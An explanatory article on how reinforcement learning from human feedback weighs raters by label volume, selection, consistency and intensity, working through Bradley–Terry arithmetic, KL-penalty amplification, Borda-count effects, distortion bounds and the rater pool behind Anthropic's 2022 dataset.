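# Do intense or certain raters dominate what feedback-trained models learn?

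## How models learn from feedback, and four ways a rater can count for more

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training an AI system on people's judgments of its output. Developers use it to turn a language model, which at first only continues text, into an assistant that answers questions the way people like. The people who judge the output, called raters, may be paid annotators or ordinary users clicking a thumbs-up. Raters disagree, and some hold their views much more firmly than others. Do raters with strong or settled views shape the trained system more than their numbers warrant?

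Suppose ten people in an office share an AI tool that writes up their meetings. Two of them want bullet points and pick them every time the tool offers a choice. The other eight slightly prefer paragraphs, but on a busy day they click whichever version is on the left. The tool's maker trains on those clicks and gives everyone the same format. Most of the office prefers paragraphs, but the tool may still learn to use bullet points. A headcount leaves out how many clicks each person made, who clicked at all, how reliably each person picked the same format, and how much the format matters to them. People often treat these four things as one, but they don't all shift the result in the same direction.

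### From two answers to a trained model

The usual procedure starts with a comparison between two answers, and the rater's choice is the label. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) described how crowdworkers for the AI company Anthropic chatted with a model, saw two possible responses at each turn, and chose the more helpful and honest one. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, people are asked to choose because telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. The chosen answer only has to be better than the alternative on the screen, so both may be wrong.

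A label covers one pair of answers to one prompt, but the finished system will face many prompts that no rater saw. Developers therefore fit a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled this idea up to modern deep learning. Its raters compared clips, one or two seconds long, of simulated robots and Atari games. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. Across the experiments, people judged less than 1% of what the system did, and the reward model scored the rest. A single rater can matter because a choice about one pair also shifts the scores of answers that the rater never saw.

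Getting from choices to scores takes an assumption about how the two are related. The most common one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the two scores, and σ, the logistic function, converts any number to one between 0 and 1. If A scores one point more than B, the formula gives a 73% chance that a rater prefers A. A gap of zero gives 50%, and a gap of three gives about 95%. Christiano's team compared this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts who wins. Only the difference matters, so adding ten to every score doesn't change the predictions.

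The percentages can be quite accurate. Bai and colleagues checked them against held-out comparisons and found that a reward model trained only on helpfulness labels predicted the choices very well, while one trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness labels was slightly under-confident. But an accurate 73% only describes the labels as a whole. Every rater might choose A 73% of the time, or 73% of the labels might come from people who always choose A and the rest from people who never do. The reward model outputs the same gap in both cases.

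Fitting the scores means choosing them so as to make the observed labels as likely as possible. For a single label, where the rater chose A, the quantity that training tries to reduce (the loss) is

loss = −log σ(r(A) − r(B))

If A is already one point ahead, the loss is 0.31 when the rater chooses A and 1.31 when the rater chooses B. A label's pull on the score gap equals one minus the probability the model had given to that choice, so the pull is 0.27 for the expected label and 0.73 for the surprising one. A label that the model already predicts with 99% confidence barely moves it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, makes the corresponding point about data collection, that comparisons with a nearly certain outcome contribute little information.

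This loss doesn't identify the rater. The standard setup is pooled training, which fits one reward model to everyone's labels without identifying who gave each label. Liu and colleagues point out that this assumes all raters share the same underlying preferences, and that where they don't, the scores can be biased and the trained model can be a poor fit for the people it is meant to serve. Christiano and colleagues allowed for human error by assuming a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, but they assumed the same 10% throughout.

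Next, developers train the language model against the scores. It writes answers, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty holds the model close to its starting point, because the scores become unreliable for text very unlike anything the raters compared. The strength of this penalty affects how strongly the model favors one answer when raters disagree. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the ideal solution, in which the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability times e^(r/τ), where r is the score and τ the strength of the penalty. If answers A and B start out equally likely and A scores one point higher, then with τ = 1 the trained model produces A 73% of the time, the same rate at which raters chose it. With τ = 0.1, the odds in favor of A are about 22,000 to 1. So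 when the penalty is weak, a modest lead in the scores, whatever its source, can make one answer almost the only one users see.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) avoids the separate reward model by rearranging that solution to use the ratio between an answer's new and old probability as its score. Developers can then put this ratio into the loss above and train the language model directly on the labelled pairs. DPO keeps the Bradley–Terry assumption and normally pools the raters in the same way.

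Outsiders cannot easily tell how much the newest assistants still depend on human labels. Lambert reports that professional workforces produce the preference data for the most popular language models, but that the balance between human and AI-generated labels is unknown.

### When the label is a by-product of use

An engagement-trained system learns to predict or increase clicks, likes, replies, shares or time spent. Its labels are records of how people use the product, and users are not asked to compare anything.

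The "For You" feed of the social network X works this way. According to the company's public description of the code (X, 2026), a model uses a user's own history of likes, replies and shares to predict how likely that user is to react to each candidate post in each of fifteen ways, from liking it to reporting it. The post's score is a weighted sum of these probabilities, with negative weights for reactions such as blocking the author. The company sets the weights and can change them easily. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) notes that the weights X published in August 2026 cut the value of a reply from 13.5 to 5.0. A post with a 4% chance of drawing a reply from the user used to gain 0.54 points for it and now gains 0.20. Outsiders can't check much beyond this outline. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) examines the company's 2025 release and traces how the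 feed narrows down some 1,700 candidate posts, but finds that the parts that filter and rank posts were among the least open to inspection.

Unlike the RLHF pipeline, such a feed makes separate predictions for each user. If the office tool worked this way, the two people who prefer bullet points would get them and the rest would get paragraphs. One user's strong reactions don't directly decide what another user sees, but they can still influence it indirectly, because a single model learns from everybody's behaviour.

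Labels from ordinary use can also train a shared model instead of producing predictions for each user. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, used data on which suggestions people accept or reject to train a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. That model receives more than 400 million requests per day. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a similar loop for the company's larger coding model. Cursor releases a version, converts users' responses into rewards, and can ship an improved version every five hours. In one round of tests, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Cursor was still exploring versions tailored to particular organisations, so all these users' responses shaped the same model, much as paid annotators' labels do, although nobody had asked the users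 for labels.

### Volume, selection, certainty and intensity

*Volume* is the number of labels one rater contributes. Suppose two colleagues have the same taste, consistency and stake in the result, and both answer every comparison they receive. If one receives 200 comparisons and the other 20, the first contributes ten times as many terms to the loss.

*Selection* is the process that decides who gives feedback at all. It is easy to confuse with volume, because someone who never responds has a volume of zero. To pull the two apart, let each person who responds give exactly one label, and picture two offices with identical staff. In the first office the question pops up for everyone. In the second it appears only in the desktop version, so the people who read their summaries on a phone never see it. Views, consistency and stakes are the same in both offices, but the second dataset is missing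 the phone readers. (Real selection is rarely this innocent. If the feedback form sits behind three menus, mostly annoyed people will find it.)

*Certainty*, or consistency, is how reliably a rater gives the same verdict on the same or equivalent items. Suppose two colleagues each give 50 labels, and each loses two minutes when an answer is in the wrong format. One picks bullet points 48 times. The other also likes bullet points but labels during phone calls, and picks bullet points 30 times. Statisticians often express this reliability by giving each rater an extra number, β, so that the chance of preferring A becomes σ(β(r(A) − r(B))). At a score gap of one, a rater with β = 3 chooses A about 95% of the time and a rater with β = 0.2 about 55%. A single β is a crude summary because, as Liu and colleagues observe, the same person may be reliable on some kinds of prompt and much less reliable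 on others.

Certainty in this sense is a property of the answers, so a person can feel very sure today and choose the opposite next week. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that some labels have no opinion behind them. They cite survey research from 1964 in which people asked the same political question months apart gave more or less random answers. Repeating an item later or rewording it can expose such cases, but not a rater who steadily answers a different question from the one intended. If one person takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both may be perfectly consistent, and a developer can learn little about what either values from their disagreement.

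*Intensity* is how much better one outcome is than another for the rater, whether or not the label shows it. Two colleagues might each give 50 labels and pick bullet points 45 times. For one it's a matter of taste, but the other uses a screen reader and loses half an hour when a summary is in long paragraphs. Their labels look identical. Some interfaces let raters mark a preference as slight or strong, but according to Lambert, developers have commonly reduced the answer to a plain choice before fitting the reward model.

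The Bradley–Terry formula also makes certainty and intensity hard to separate. A rater with β = 3 and a score gap of one produces the same pattern of choices as a rater with β = 1 and a gap of three, so a developer can't tell from the choices alone whether someone cares three times as much or is just three times as attentive. Reading a lopsided win rate as a large difference in value assumes that certainty and intensity go together. They sometimes do, but many people have trivial preferences that never waver, such as those about spelling, and many are torn over decisions that matter enormously to them.

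### What it means to dominate, and when extra weight is fair

A group dominates when its influence on the trained model is out of proportion to its share of the people affected. The two bullet-point fans are a fifth of the office, so they dominate if they account for half of the total pull on the scores, even if paragraphs come out ahead. The people affected are usually the model's users. A few dozen annotators are a negligible share of an assistant's users, so the relevant share is that of the users who resemble them. If most of the labels come from people who like blunt answers but only a fifth of users do, that taste dominates.

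It isn't always a mistake for some raters to count for more. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles that raters can play, each of which calls for a different mix of people. Raters may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for. In OpenAI's InstructGPT project, for example, the researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they tended to turn away applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Raters may also supply evidence. If the question is whether an answer is true, people who know the subject should count for more, but if it is what the public finds offensive, the raters should mirror the public. Finally, raters may hold authority, like a small legislature. That authority comes from being a random or representative sample, so weighting raters by consistency would undermine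 it. Coyne advises splitting the rating task into separate dimensions and deciding which role the raters have in each.

Some methods favour consistent raters on purpose. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates how reliable each annotator is, then gives more weight to comparisons on which the reliable annotators agree and less to those on which they split. This seems sensible for factual errors, where a consistent rater may well be better informed. It is harder to defend for preferences about format, such as bullet points or paragraphs. Someone who wavers between the two isn't a worse judge of what suits them, and the weighting makes the model learn less from controversial comparisons.

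The argument for giving intense raters more weight is that they may have more at stake. Suppose the colleague with the screen reader is one of the two people who prefer bullet points, and she loses thirty minutes when the text is in paragraphs. Each of the eight who prefer paragraphs loses only two minutes when it is in bullet points. The office would then lose sixteen minutes with bullet points and at least thirty with paragraphs, so bullet points would save time overall even though eight of the ten people like them less.

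## A worked example: a firm minority against a lukewarm majority

Labels record which format each person clicked, not how many minutes the office stands to lose, so whether the tool learns bullet points depends largely on how consistently the other eight people click on paragraphs. Suppose the two bullet-point fans always pick bullet points. If the other eight pick paragraphs 60% of the time, bullet points get 52% of the labels. If they pick paragraphs 65% of the time, bullet points get 48%, so a small change in attention among people who barely care is enough to switch the format for everyone.

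### Adding up the two groups

In the general case, a share q of the raters prefers answer A to answer B by an amount a, and the rest prefer B by an amount b. These amounts are the raters' intensities. Assume for now that everyone labels the same pair equally often and follows the Bradley–Terry model with the same sharpness β. The first group then picks A with probability σ(βa) and the second with probability σ(−βb), so A's share of the pooled labels is

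P(A wins) = q·σ(βa) + (1 − q)·σ(−βb)

It helps to rewrite σ using the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1 and passes through zero. Since σ(z) = ½ + ½·tanh(z/2),

P(A wins) = ½ + ½·[q·tanh(βa/2) − (1 − q)·tanh(βb/2)]

So A wins more than half the labels when q·tanh(βa/2) is larger than (1 − q)·tanh(βb/2). On a single pair, a reward model fits best when its score gap reproduces the pooled win rate, so the best-fitting model scores A higher under the same condition.

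A rater's effective weight, tanh(β·gap/2), measures how far their labels move the pooled win rate away from one half, per label, relative to the most any rater could move it. It equals the share of the time they pick their favourite answer minus the share of the time they pick the other one, so it ranges from 0 for a rater who picks at random to 1 for a rater who always picks their favourite.

Suppose the minority, who prefer A, make up 30% of raters (q = 0.3). With βa = 4, they pick A 98.2% of the time. With βb = 0.5, the majority picks B 62.2% of the time. A then gets 55.9% of the labels, and the minority supplies 63% of the total pull, so it dominates. But if the majority is moderately firmer, with βb = 2, it picks B 88.1% of the time and A's share drops to 37.8%. The minority can recover almost none of that loss by caring more, since raising βa tenfold, from 4 to 40, lifts A's share only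 to 38.3%.

A minority of 30% can supply at most 30% of the labels. To pass half, A needs more than 20 additional percentage points from the majority who prefer B, or more than 28.6% of their labels. A minority that always picks A therefore wins only if the majority picks B less than 71.4% of the time. For a minority that makes up a fraction q of the raters, the limit is 1/(2(1 − q)). This is 62.5% for a minority of 20% and 55.6% for a minority of 10%, so a very small minority can win this way only if the majority chooses almost at random.

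### Certainty counts, and intensity only through it

| β × gap | Picks the favourite | Effective weight | Effective weight ÷ (β × gap) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 0.24 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 0.76 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.96 | 0.24 |
| 40 | almost 100% | 1.00 | 0.025 |

At the top of the table, effective weight grows roughly in proportion to the gap. If every rater were this unsure, A would win when qa exceeds (1 − q)b, which is also the condition for A to have the higher average utility. At the bottom, every rater has a weight of 1, so the option with more supporters wins. Pooled training therefore falls between maximizing average utility and taking a majority vote, and it moves toward a majority vote as raters become more consistent.

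In the first case above (βa = 4, βb = 0.5), A has the higher average utility and gets most of the labels. In the second (βa = 4, βb = 2), B has a slightly higher average utility and gets most of the labels. In the third (βa = 40, βb = 2), the minority prefers A so strongly that A is far better on average, yet B still gets 61.7% of the labels.

So far β has been the same for everyone. If it varies, a rater's weight depends only on the product of β and the gap. A rater who cares a lot (a gap of 10) but labels in a rush (β = 0.2) has a product of 2 and a weight of 0.76. A rater who cares little (a gap of 0.5) but labels very carefully (β = 8) has a product of 4 and a weight of 0.96. Pooled training therefore weights raters by certainty, and intensity matters only if it makes a person's choices steadier. Once the choices are steady, further intensity has no effect.

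In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) write that the usual method "amplifies the influence of uncertain users while diminishing that of confident ones". This seems to contradict the example above, but they judge influence by average utility, under which a person who cares ten times as much should count ten times as much. By that standard, confident raters have too little influence, as the last column of the table shows, even though they still have more per person than anyone else.

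In their own example, 70% of users prefer one option by 1 and the other 30% prefer the alternative by some larger amount M. With β = 1, the 70% pick their favourite 73.1% of the time, just above the 71.4% limit. The majority's option gets at least 51% of the labels however large M is, so the loss to the 30% can grow without bound.

The paper overstates its case when it says that, in the limit, the users who care most strongly are ignored. Its formula, which covers many pairs at once, gives each user a weight inversely proportional to the strength of their preferences, but then multiplies that weight by the preferences themselves. The product therefore approaches a constant instead of zero, so the most confident user keeps a full vote but gains no extra influence by caring more.

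### Volume and selection as multipliers

If each member of the minority gives v times as many labels as each member of the majority, v multiplies the minority's side of the inequality, and A wins when v·q·tanh(βa/2) exceeds (1 − q)·tanh(βb/2). In the earlier case where the minority was losing, doubling the number of labels each of its members gives raises A's share from 37.8% to 51.7%. The number of labels has no upper limit, so a rater who can't gain more influence through certainty can still gain it by labelling more.

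Selection can produce the same number. If half of the majority never responds and everyone else gives one label, A again wins 51.7%, because the ratio between the two groups' labels is the same. A developer who sees only the pooled labels can't tell whether people in the minority gave more labels each or many people in the majority gave none. Capping the labels per person would fix the first problem but not the second.

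### Why consistent labels are easier to fit

When training starts with a score gap of zero, every label pulls with a strength of 0.5 toward the answer the rater chose, whoever gave it. People sometimes say that consistent raters are "easier to fit" for a reward model, but on a single pair this doesn't mean that their labels pull harder than anyone else's.

In 1,000 labels from the first case, the firm 30% contribute about 295 for A and 5 for B, a surplus of about 290 for A. The lukewarm 70% contribute about 436 for B and 264 for A. Most of these cancel out, leaving a surplus of only about 171 for B from more than twice as many labels. A's score therefore rises relative to B's. As it does, labels for A become less surprising and move the scores less, while labels for B move them more. The two effects balance at a gap of 0.237, where the Bradley–Terry formula predicts a 55.9% win rate for A.

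If we add 1,000 coin flips to the same data, A still leads with 52.9%, but the gap halves to 0.118. Because random labels cancel out on average, careless raters can't change the expected winner here. They do shrink its lead, and the size of the lead matters a great deal in the next stage of training.

A real reward model uses the same parameters to score different answers to many prompts. A rater who always picks the answer with bullet points pushes those parameters in a similar direction each time, while a rater who picks at random pushes them in scattered directions that should mostly cancel. This is a good reason to expect the one-pair result to carry over to trained networks, though the argument is based on the loss function, not on a measurement.

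The experiment by Aouad and colleagues comes close to testing it. They simulated 200 people by giving a language model real people's survey responses, then had it estimate how likely each person was to prefer one answer over another across 43,834 pairs. They fitted a linear reward model to labels drawn from those probabilities. The pooled fit pointed 63° away from the direction of average utility and disagreed with the average preference on about 12% of pairs. Replacing the usual loss with one that counts only whether each prediction is right or wrong cut these figures to 41° and 8%.

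So pooled training can miss average utility by a fair margin even among people with realistic differences. But the experiment doesn't isolate the firmest personas, so it doesn't show whether they had too much influence or too little. A direct test would hold each rater's number of labels fixed and vary only their consistency. The alternative loss wouldn't help the losing side in the two-group example. On a single pair, it picks whichever answer has more labels, just as the usual loss does. Its guarantee also requires disagreement to be symmetric around the average, which isn't the case when a small, intense minority faces a lukewarm majority.

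### From a narrow lead to nearly every answer

A reward gap of 0.237 is small, but training the language model against the scores can magnify it. In the ideal solution from the previous section, training multiplies the odds of A over B by e^(gap/τ), where τ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Developers usually measure how far the model has moved with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two probability distributions, so τ is the KL coefficient.

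Suppose the starting model writes A and B equally often. With τ = 0.05, an illustrative value, training multiplies the odds of A by about 114, so the model writes A 99.1% of the time, even though just 30% of raters prefer A and it won only a narrow majority of the labels.

The same arithmetic works against the minority when it loses. In the case where A won 37.8% of the labels, τ = 0.05 gives odds of about 21,000 to 1 in favour of B. Including 1,000 of the coin flips described earlier leaves the ranking unchanged but cuts the 114-fold multiplier to about 11, so the model can keep producing the losing answer.

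Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, introduced the term "preference collapse" for cases where the trained model almost never reflects the minority's preference. They show that this can happen even if the reward model captures human preferences perfectly. With no penalty, a 51% preference would become a 100% one, because a system that only maximizes its score always gives the highest-scoring answer. With a penalty coefficient of 0.1, they calculate, any preference above 70% becomes one above 99%.

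Their main concern, however, is the starting model. Because the reward only multiplies the starting model's odds, any imbalance in them carries over. If the starting model wrote A only 1% of the time, the 114-fold boost to its odds would bring A to just 53%. If it never wrote A, no reward could make A appear. The trained model reproduces the reward model's percentages only if the coefficient is exactly 1 and the starting model gives all answers equal probability, which no real language model does. A coefficient of 1 is also unusual. *ARMOR* (2026), which analyses KL penalties in language model training, describes that value as extreme.

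Xiao and colleagues tested how uneven starting models are by sampling two answers to each prompt from two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, and measuring how the probability divided between the two answers. One answer very often had nearly all of it, while the reward model's split was much more even. The researchers suspect that length explains part of this, since each added word lowers a text's probability. The finding also has limited meaning for users, because it compares two particular texts and a model can produce countless texts with bullet points. A model could assign one of those texts a far lower probability than a particular paragraph and still use bullet points half the time.

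Their remedy is to replace the KL penalty with a bonus for varied output, chosen so that the ideal solution reproduces the reward model's percentages. In its pure form, this ruined the smaller model's writing, raising its perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the text is, from about 7 to over 2,300. Applying the bonus only to answers the starting model would plausibly give worked better, reducing the mismatch with the reward model from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. Matching the percentages would stop a model from always giving the answer that is narrowly ahead, but the firm 30% would still get their answer 55.9% of the time, because the method takes the pooled win rate as given.

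A later paper, *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), argues instead that the pressure to collapse comes from maximizing expected reward, and that the KL penalty only opposes it. This is compatible with the earlier analysis because maximization drives the sharpening, while the starting model affects which answer benefits. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how severe the sharpening can be in toy models. With a coefficient of 0.02, nearly all outputs earned the reward, but their variety collapsed from all eight starting points. The reward was a pass-or-fail check, so no raters were involved.

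### More than two answers: the Borda count

With three or more answers, a group can gain from how others rank the alternatives. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study what they call hidden context, which is anything that affects a label but isn't given to the reward model, such as the rater's identity. They prove that pooled training with the Bradley–Terry loss ranks answers by their Borda count, the average share of comparisons that an answer wins.

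The theorem assumes a finite set of answers, unlimited labels, and pairs drawn uniformly at random. It also assumes that the reward model can assign any score to any answer, with a mild penalty on large scores. With only two answers, ranking by Borda count is the same as ranking by the pooled win rate, but adding a third answer can change the winner.

Imagine a different office of ten, where everyone is perfectly consistent. Six people like paragraphs best, then bullet points, then tables. Four like bullet points best, then tables, then paragraphs. Paragraphs beat each alternative by six to four, for a Borda count of 60%. Bullet points lose to paragraphs by six to four but beat tables by ten to nothing, for a Borda count of 70%. The reward model therefore scores bullet points highest, even though most of the office likes paragraphs best. This happens because the comparisons include tables,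 not because the four are more certain or label more.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that an answer's Borda count is the average, across raters, of its percentile in each rater's own ranking of the available answers. An answer that moves from a rater's 50th to their 60th percentile gains as much as one that moves from the 90th to the 100th, even if the rater values the second step far more. When utilities are roughly normally distributed, extreme values therefore count for less than they would in an average of the utilities. They note that this can be good or bad, since catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous.

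The paper's main example is an AI assistant that helps high-school students apply to college. The company asks its customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Most customers are well off and would rather see something else, so the assistant learns to mention the grant less. This slightly helps the majority but seriously hurts the students who need the money.

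In the paper's model, a given rater in a given context always picks the answer with the higher utility, however small the difference, so everyone with a preference has an effective weight of 1. If 80% of customers are well off, information about the grant gets 20% of the labels, whether it is worth ten dollars or a whole education to the other 20%.

With Bradley–Terry choices, the grant would win if the well-off students cared so little that they clicked almost at random, picking the other content less than 62.5% of the time. So the example depends on these students always picking the other content, even though they hardly care. That seems realistic here, because it's easy to recognise and skip information about aid you can't get. It would be less realistic for two answers that differ only slightly in tone.

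The paper's framework can also include noise, by treating a rater's momentary errors as part of the hidden context. If the hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer, independently and without favouring either side, pooled training does rank answers by average utility. The ranking can go wrong when the variation is tied to particular answers, as with the grant. The paper proves that for every method that uses comparisons alone, there is some population whose average utilities it will rank incorrectly, even with unlimited data.

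They also checked the theory on trained models. In a synthetic test, answers were numbers between 0 and 1. Up to 0.8, everyone valued an answer at its own number. From 0.8 upward, half the raters valued it at twice that number and half at nothing, so average utility kept rising. The Borda count falls by about half at that point, and the learned scores closely followed the Borda count. In a second test they trained language-model reward models on Anthropic's data, where one set of labels judges helpfulness and another harmlessness. They measured how often each model scored a harmful answer to a trick prompt above a safe one. The rate was 52% with helpfulness labels alone, 4% with harmlessness labels alone and 25% with both. Pooling evidently produces a compromise in large networks too, although the two sets differ in what raters were judging and not in how consistent they were. (The paper's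 own proposal is a reward model that outputs a range of possible scores for each answer.)

Adding a third answer also complicates the finding that extra certainty barely helps. In *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, Xu and Kankanhalli (2024) consider raters who choose A over C 99% of the time and C over B 2% of the time. From these two rates, the Bradley–Terry model infers that A beats B 67% of the time, even if nobody ever compared them. But small errors in fitting the 99% change that inference a lot. If the fitted rate is 98.01%, the inferred rate is 50%, and if it is 99.99%, the inferred rate is 99.5%. (The paper gives 96% for the last figure, but its own formula yields 99.5%.) The score gap between A and C has to grow from 3.9 to 9.2 to cover those two percentage points, which also widens the gap between A and B. Firm raters can only cause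 this when nearly everybody agrees with them, since a 30% minority can't push a pooled win rate near 99% by itself.

### Reasons to misreport

Voting theorists have long known that a Borda count can reward dishonest voting, and Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters have the same incentive. In the office with three formats, suppose three of the six people who like paragraphs best still rank them first but pretend to prefer tables to bullet points. Bullet points then beat tables by only seven to three, and their Borda count drops from 70% to 55%. Paragraphs, still at 60%, now come first.

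Raters could use an even simpler tactic, which is to act more certain than they are. In the two-group formula, a lukewarm rater who picks B 62.2% of the time has an effective weight of 0.24, and always picking B would raise that to 1. In the case where A won 55.9% of the labels, fewer than a quarter of the majority would need to do this for B to win. This is barely dishonest, since they do prefer B. But if everyone did it, the labels would show only how many raters prefer each option, and would lose the little information about intensity that wavering had conveyed.

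Both tactics require some knowledge of the situation. Lying about second choices can backfire if the format you pretend to like becomes popular, so it helps to know roughly what others prefer and which answers will appear. A paid annotator who sees unrelated prompts may know neither. Always clicking on the same format is easier, and users who want to change a product's behaviour have an obvious motive to try it. The paper's argument rests on voting theory, without an experiment on raters, so it shows that the incentive exists but not how often people act on it.

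### How much average utility can be lost

Distortion puts a number on what goes missing when labels fail to convey intensity. It is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility a method delivers, in the worst case. A distortion of 1 means no loss, and a distortion of 3 means that users might get only a third of what was possible. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate it for populations in which each user's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with sharpness β. If each user gives one label, no method can guarantee a distortion below

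(β/2) / tanh(β/2)

when there are many possible answers, even with unlimited users. At β = 1 this is 1.08, so almost nothing is lost. At β = 5, where someone with the largest possible stake picks their favourite 99.3% of the time, it is about 2.53. At β = 10 it is 5.

In the proof, a firm minority gets a utility of 1 from one special answer and 0 from all others. The lukewarm majority gets 0 from the special answer and a small utility from each of the others. The group sizes are set so that every answer wins exactly half its comparisons. With β = 5 and a small utility of 0.1, the minority has to be 19.9% of the population. The special answer then has an average utility of 0.199 and each of the others 0.080, a ratio of about 2.5. Yet the label on every pair is as random as a coin flip, so no method can identify the special answer from the labels. With many answers to choose from, any method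 will almost certainly pick one of the others.

Here the intense minority has too little influence, because its effective weight stops growing while its stake keeps growing. The ratio in the formula compares β/2, the weight the minority would have if weight kept rising in proportion to intensity, with tanh(β/2), the weight it actually has.

If nothing limits how far the trained model can move from its starting point, ordinary RLHF picks the Borda winner. Its distortion is then at most the square of the unavoidable minimum, or 6.4 at β = 5. For large β, its worst-case distortion is at least about β, twice the minimum. Nash learning from human feedback achieves the minimum exactly. Instead of giving each answer a single score, it looks for a mix of answers that is preferred at least half the time over any permitted alternative.

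The result changes once the trained model has to stay near its starting point. Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion of RLHF can then grow exponentially with β. Their construction has three answers, a, b and c. As an illustration with β = 5, suppose a minority of 3% gets a utility of 1 from b and 0 from a or c, while the other 97% get 1 from c, 0.2 from a and 0 from b. The average utility is 0.194 for a and 0.03 for b. In a direct comparison, a beats b 71% of the time.

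Now suppose that c appears in the comparisons about 150 times as often as a or b. Nearly all the evidence about a and b then comes from their comparisons with c. Answer a beats c in 3.2% of them, and b does so in 3.6%, thanks to the few people who love it. The reward model therefore scores b above a. This wouldn't matter if c were available, since c scores highest. But suppose the starting model almost never writes c, and the penalty keeps it that way. With only a and b left, training moves the model toward b, which has less than a sixth of a's average utility. This time the intense minority has far too much influence, since 3% of the users decide the outcome against the other 97%.

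In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (on the ICML 2026 programme), Oko, Ulichney and colleagues trace this failure to a single feature of the construction, which is that c is common in the answers used for comparisons but very rare in the starting model's answers. (Haghtalab co-wrote both papers.) Their analysis assumes that developers clip the rewards to a limited range. In a representative regime, the distortion then grows roughly as β times B, where B bounds the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities the two distributions give any answer. If the distributions are identical, the distortion is proportional to β, the best any method can guarantee up to a constant factor.

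The three-answer example shows why the match helps. If the compared answers had come from the starting model, c would hardly ever have appeared. Most of the informative pairs would have compared a with b, a would have won 71% of them, and the reward model would have scored a above b. The earlier paper left this case open, so the two results don't contradict each other. They differ in whether raters compare the kind of answers the model in training would write.

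Developers can often arrange this by sampling both answers from the model they are about to train. They lose the match when they reuse old comparisons or borrow someone else's, as Xiao and colleagues did when they trained Llama-2-7B on Anthropic's dataset. Even with a perfect match, the theorem in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* compares RLHF only with what any method could guarantee from the same kind of labels. At β = 5, even the best of those methods can deliver as little as two-fifths of the average utility that a developer who knew everyone's stakes could achieve. The paper's plain-language summary makes the guarantee sound stronger by describing the result as nearly as useful on average as the best possible model.

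## Anthropic's 2022 dataset: about twenty people behind most of the labels

The two-group formula doesn't limit how many labels one person can give. Bai and colleagues recruited crowdworkers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and roughly 20 of them supplied about 80% of the data.

The researchers reviewed only the prolific workers and judged them mainly on how sophisticated and varied their conversations were. They guessed that people who write well also have better judgment about answers. Those who passed joined a list of "select" workers, who received the high-priority tasks from then on. Anthropic did not screen anyone on whether their choices agreed with other people's.

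It is unclear how many others shared the remaining 20%. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) lists 143 people for the public dataset, while *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) lists 115. The second figure may have been taken by mistake from a companion study, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), in which 115 of the 324 workers answered a demographic survey.

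Anthropic's researchers later labelled about 320 of the same comparisons themselves and agreed with the crowdworkers about 63% of the time, which Bai and colleagues call poor compared with similar projects. Coin flips would give 50%. Uncertainty could explain the figure if everyone shared one taste but followed it only about three-quarters of the time, since 0.755² + 0.245² is 0.63. The same figure could also arise without any uncertainty, if everyone were perfectly consistent but researchers and crowdworkers wanted different things on 37% of the pairs.

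Screening workers by agreement would have favoured people who stuck to easy topics. When Anthropic had workers rate one another's conversations, those who often raised difficult subjects tended to get lower agreement scores, because the better answer was harder to pick.

### Why a few people do most of the work

Pay is part of the explanation. Anthropic paid Mechanical Turk workers by the task, and it also hired people through Upwork, a freelancing site, and paid them by the hour. Each site supplied about half of the 30 or so select workers, yet the Mechanical Turk half usually produced 80–85% of the group's comparisons in a given week. That is about four to six times as many per person. Bai and colleagues explain that these workers opted in to more tasks and that their pay rewarded quicker conversations. (People chose which site to work on, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of pay.)

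Ganguli and colleagues report that Mechanical Turk workers were paid between $7.50 and $9.50 for a set of five conversations in which they tried to provoke harmful answers, a task known as red teaming. Workers who took half an hour per set earned $15 to $19 an hour, and working twice as fast doubled both their pay and the number of labels they left per hour. Upwork workers earned $20 an hour regardless of speed. About 50 of some 300 workers carried out roughly 80% of the 38,961 attacks. Some of them reused a template, asking for an insulting term for one group after another.

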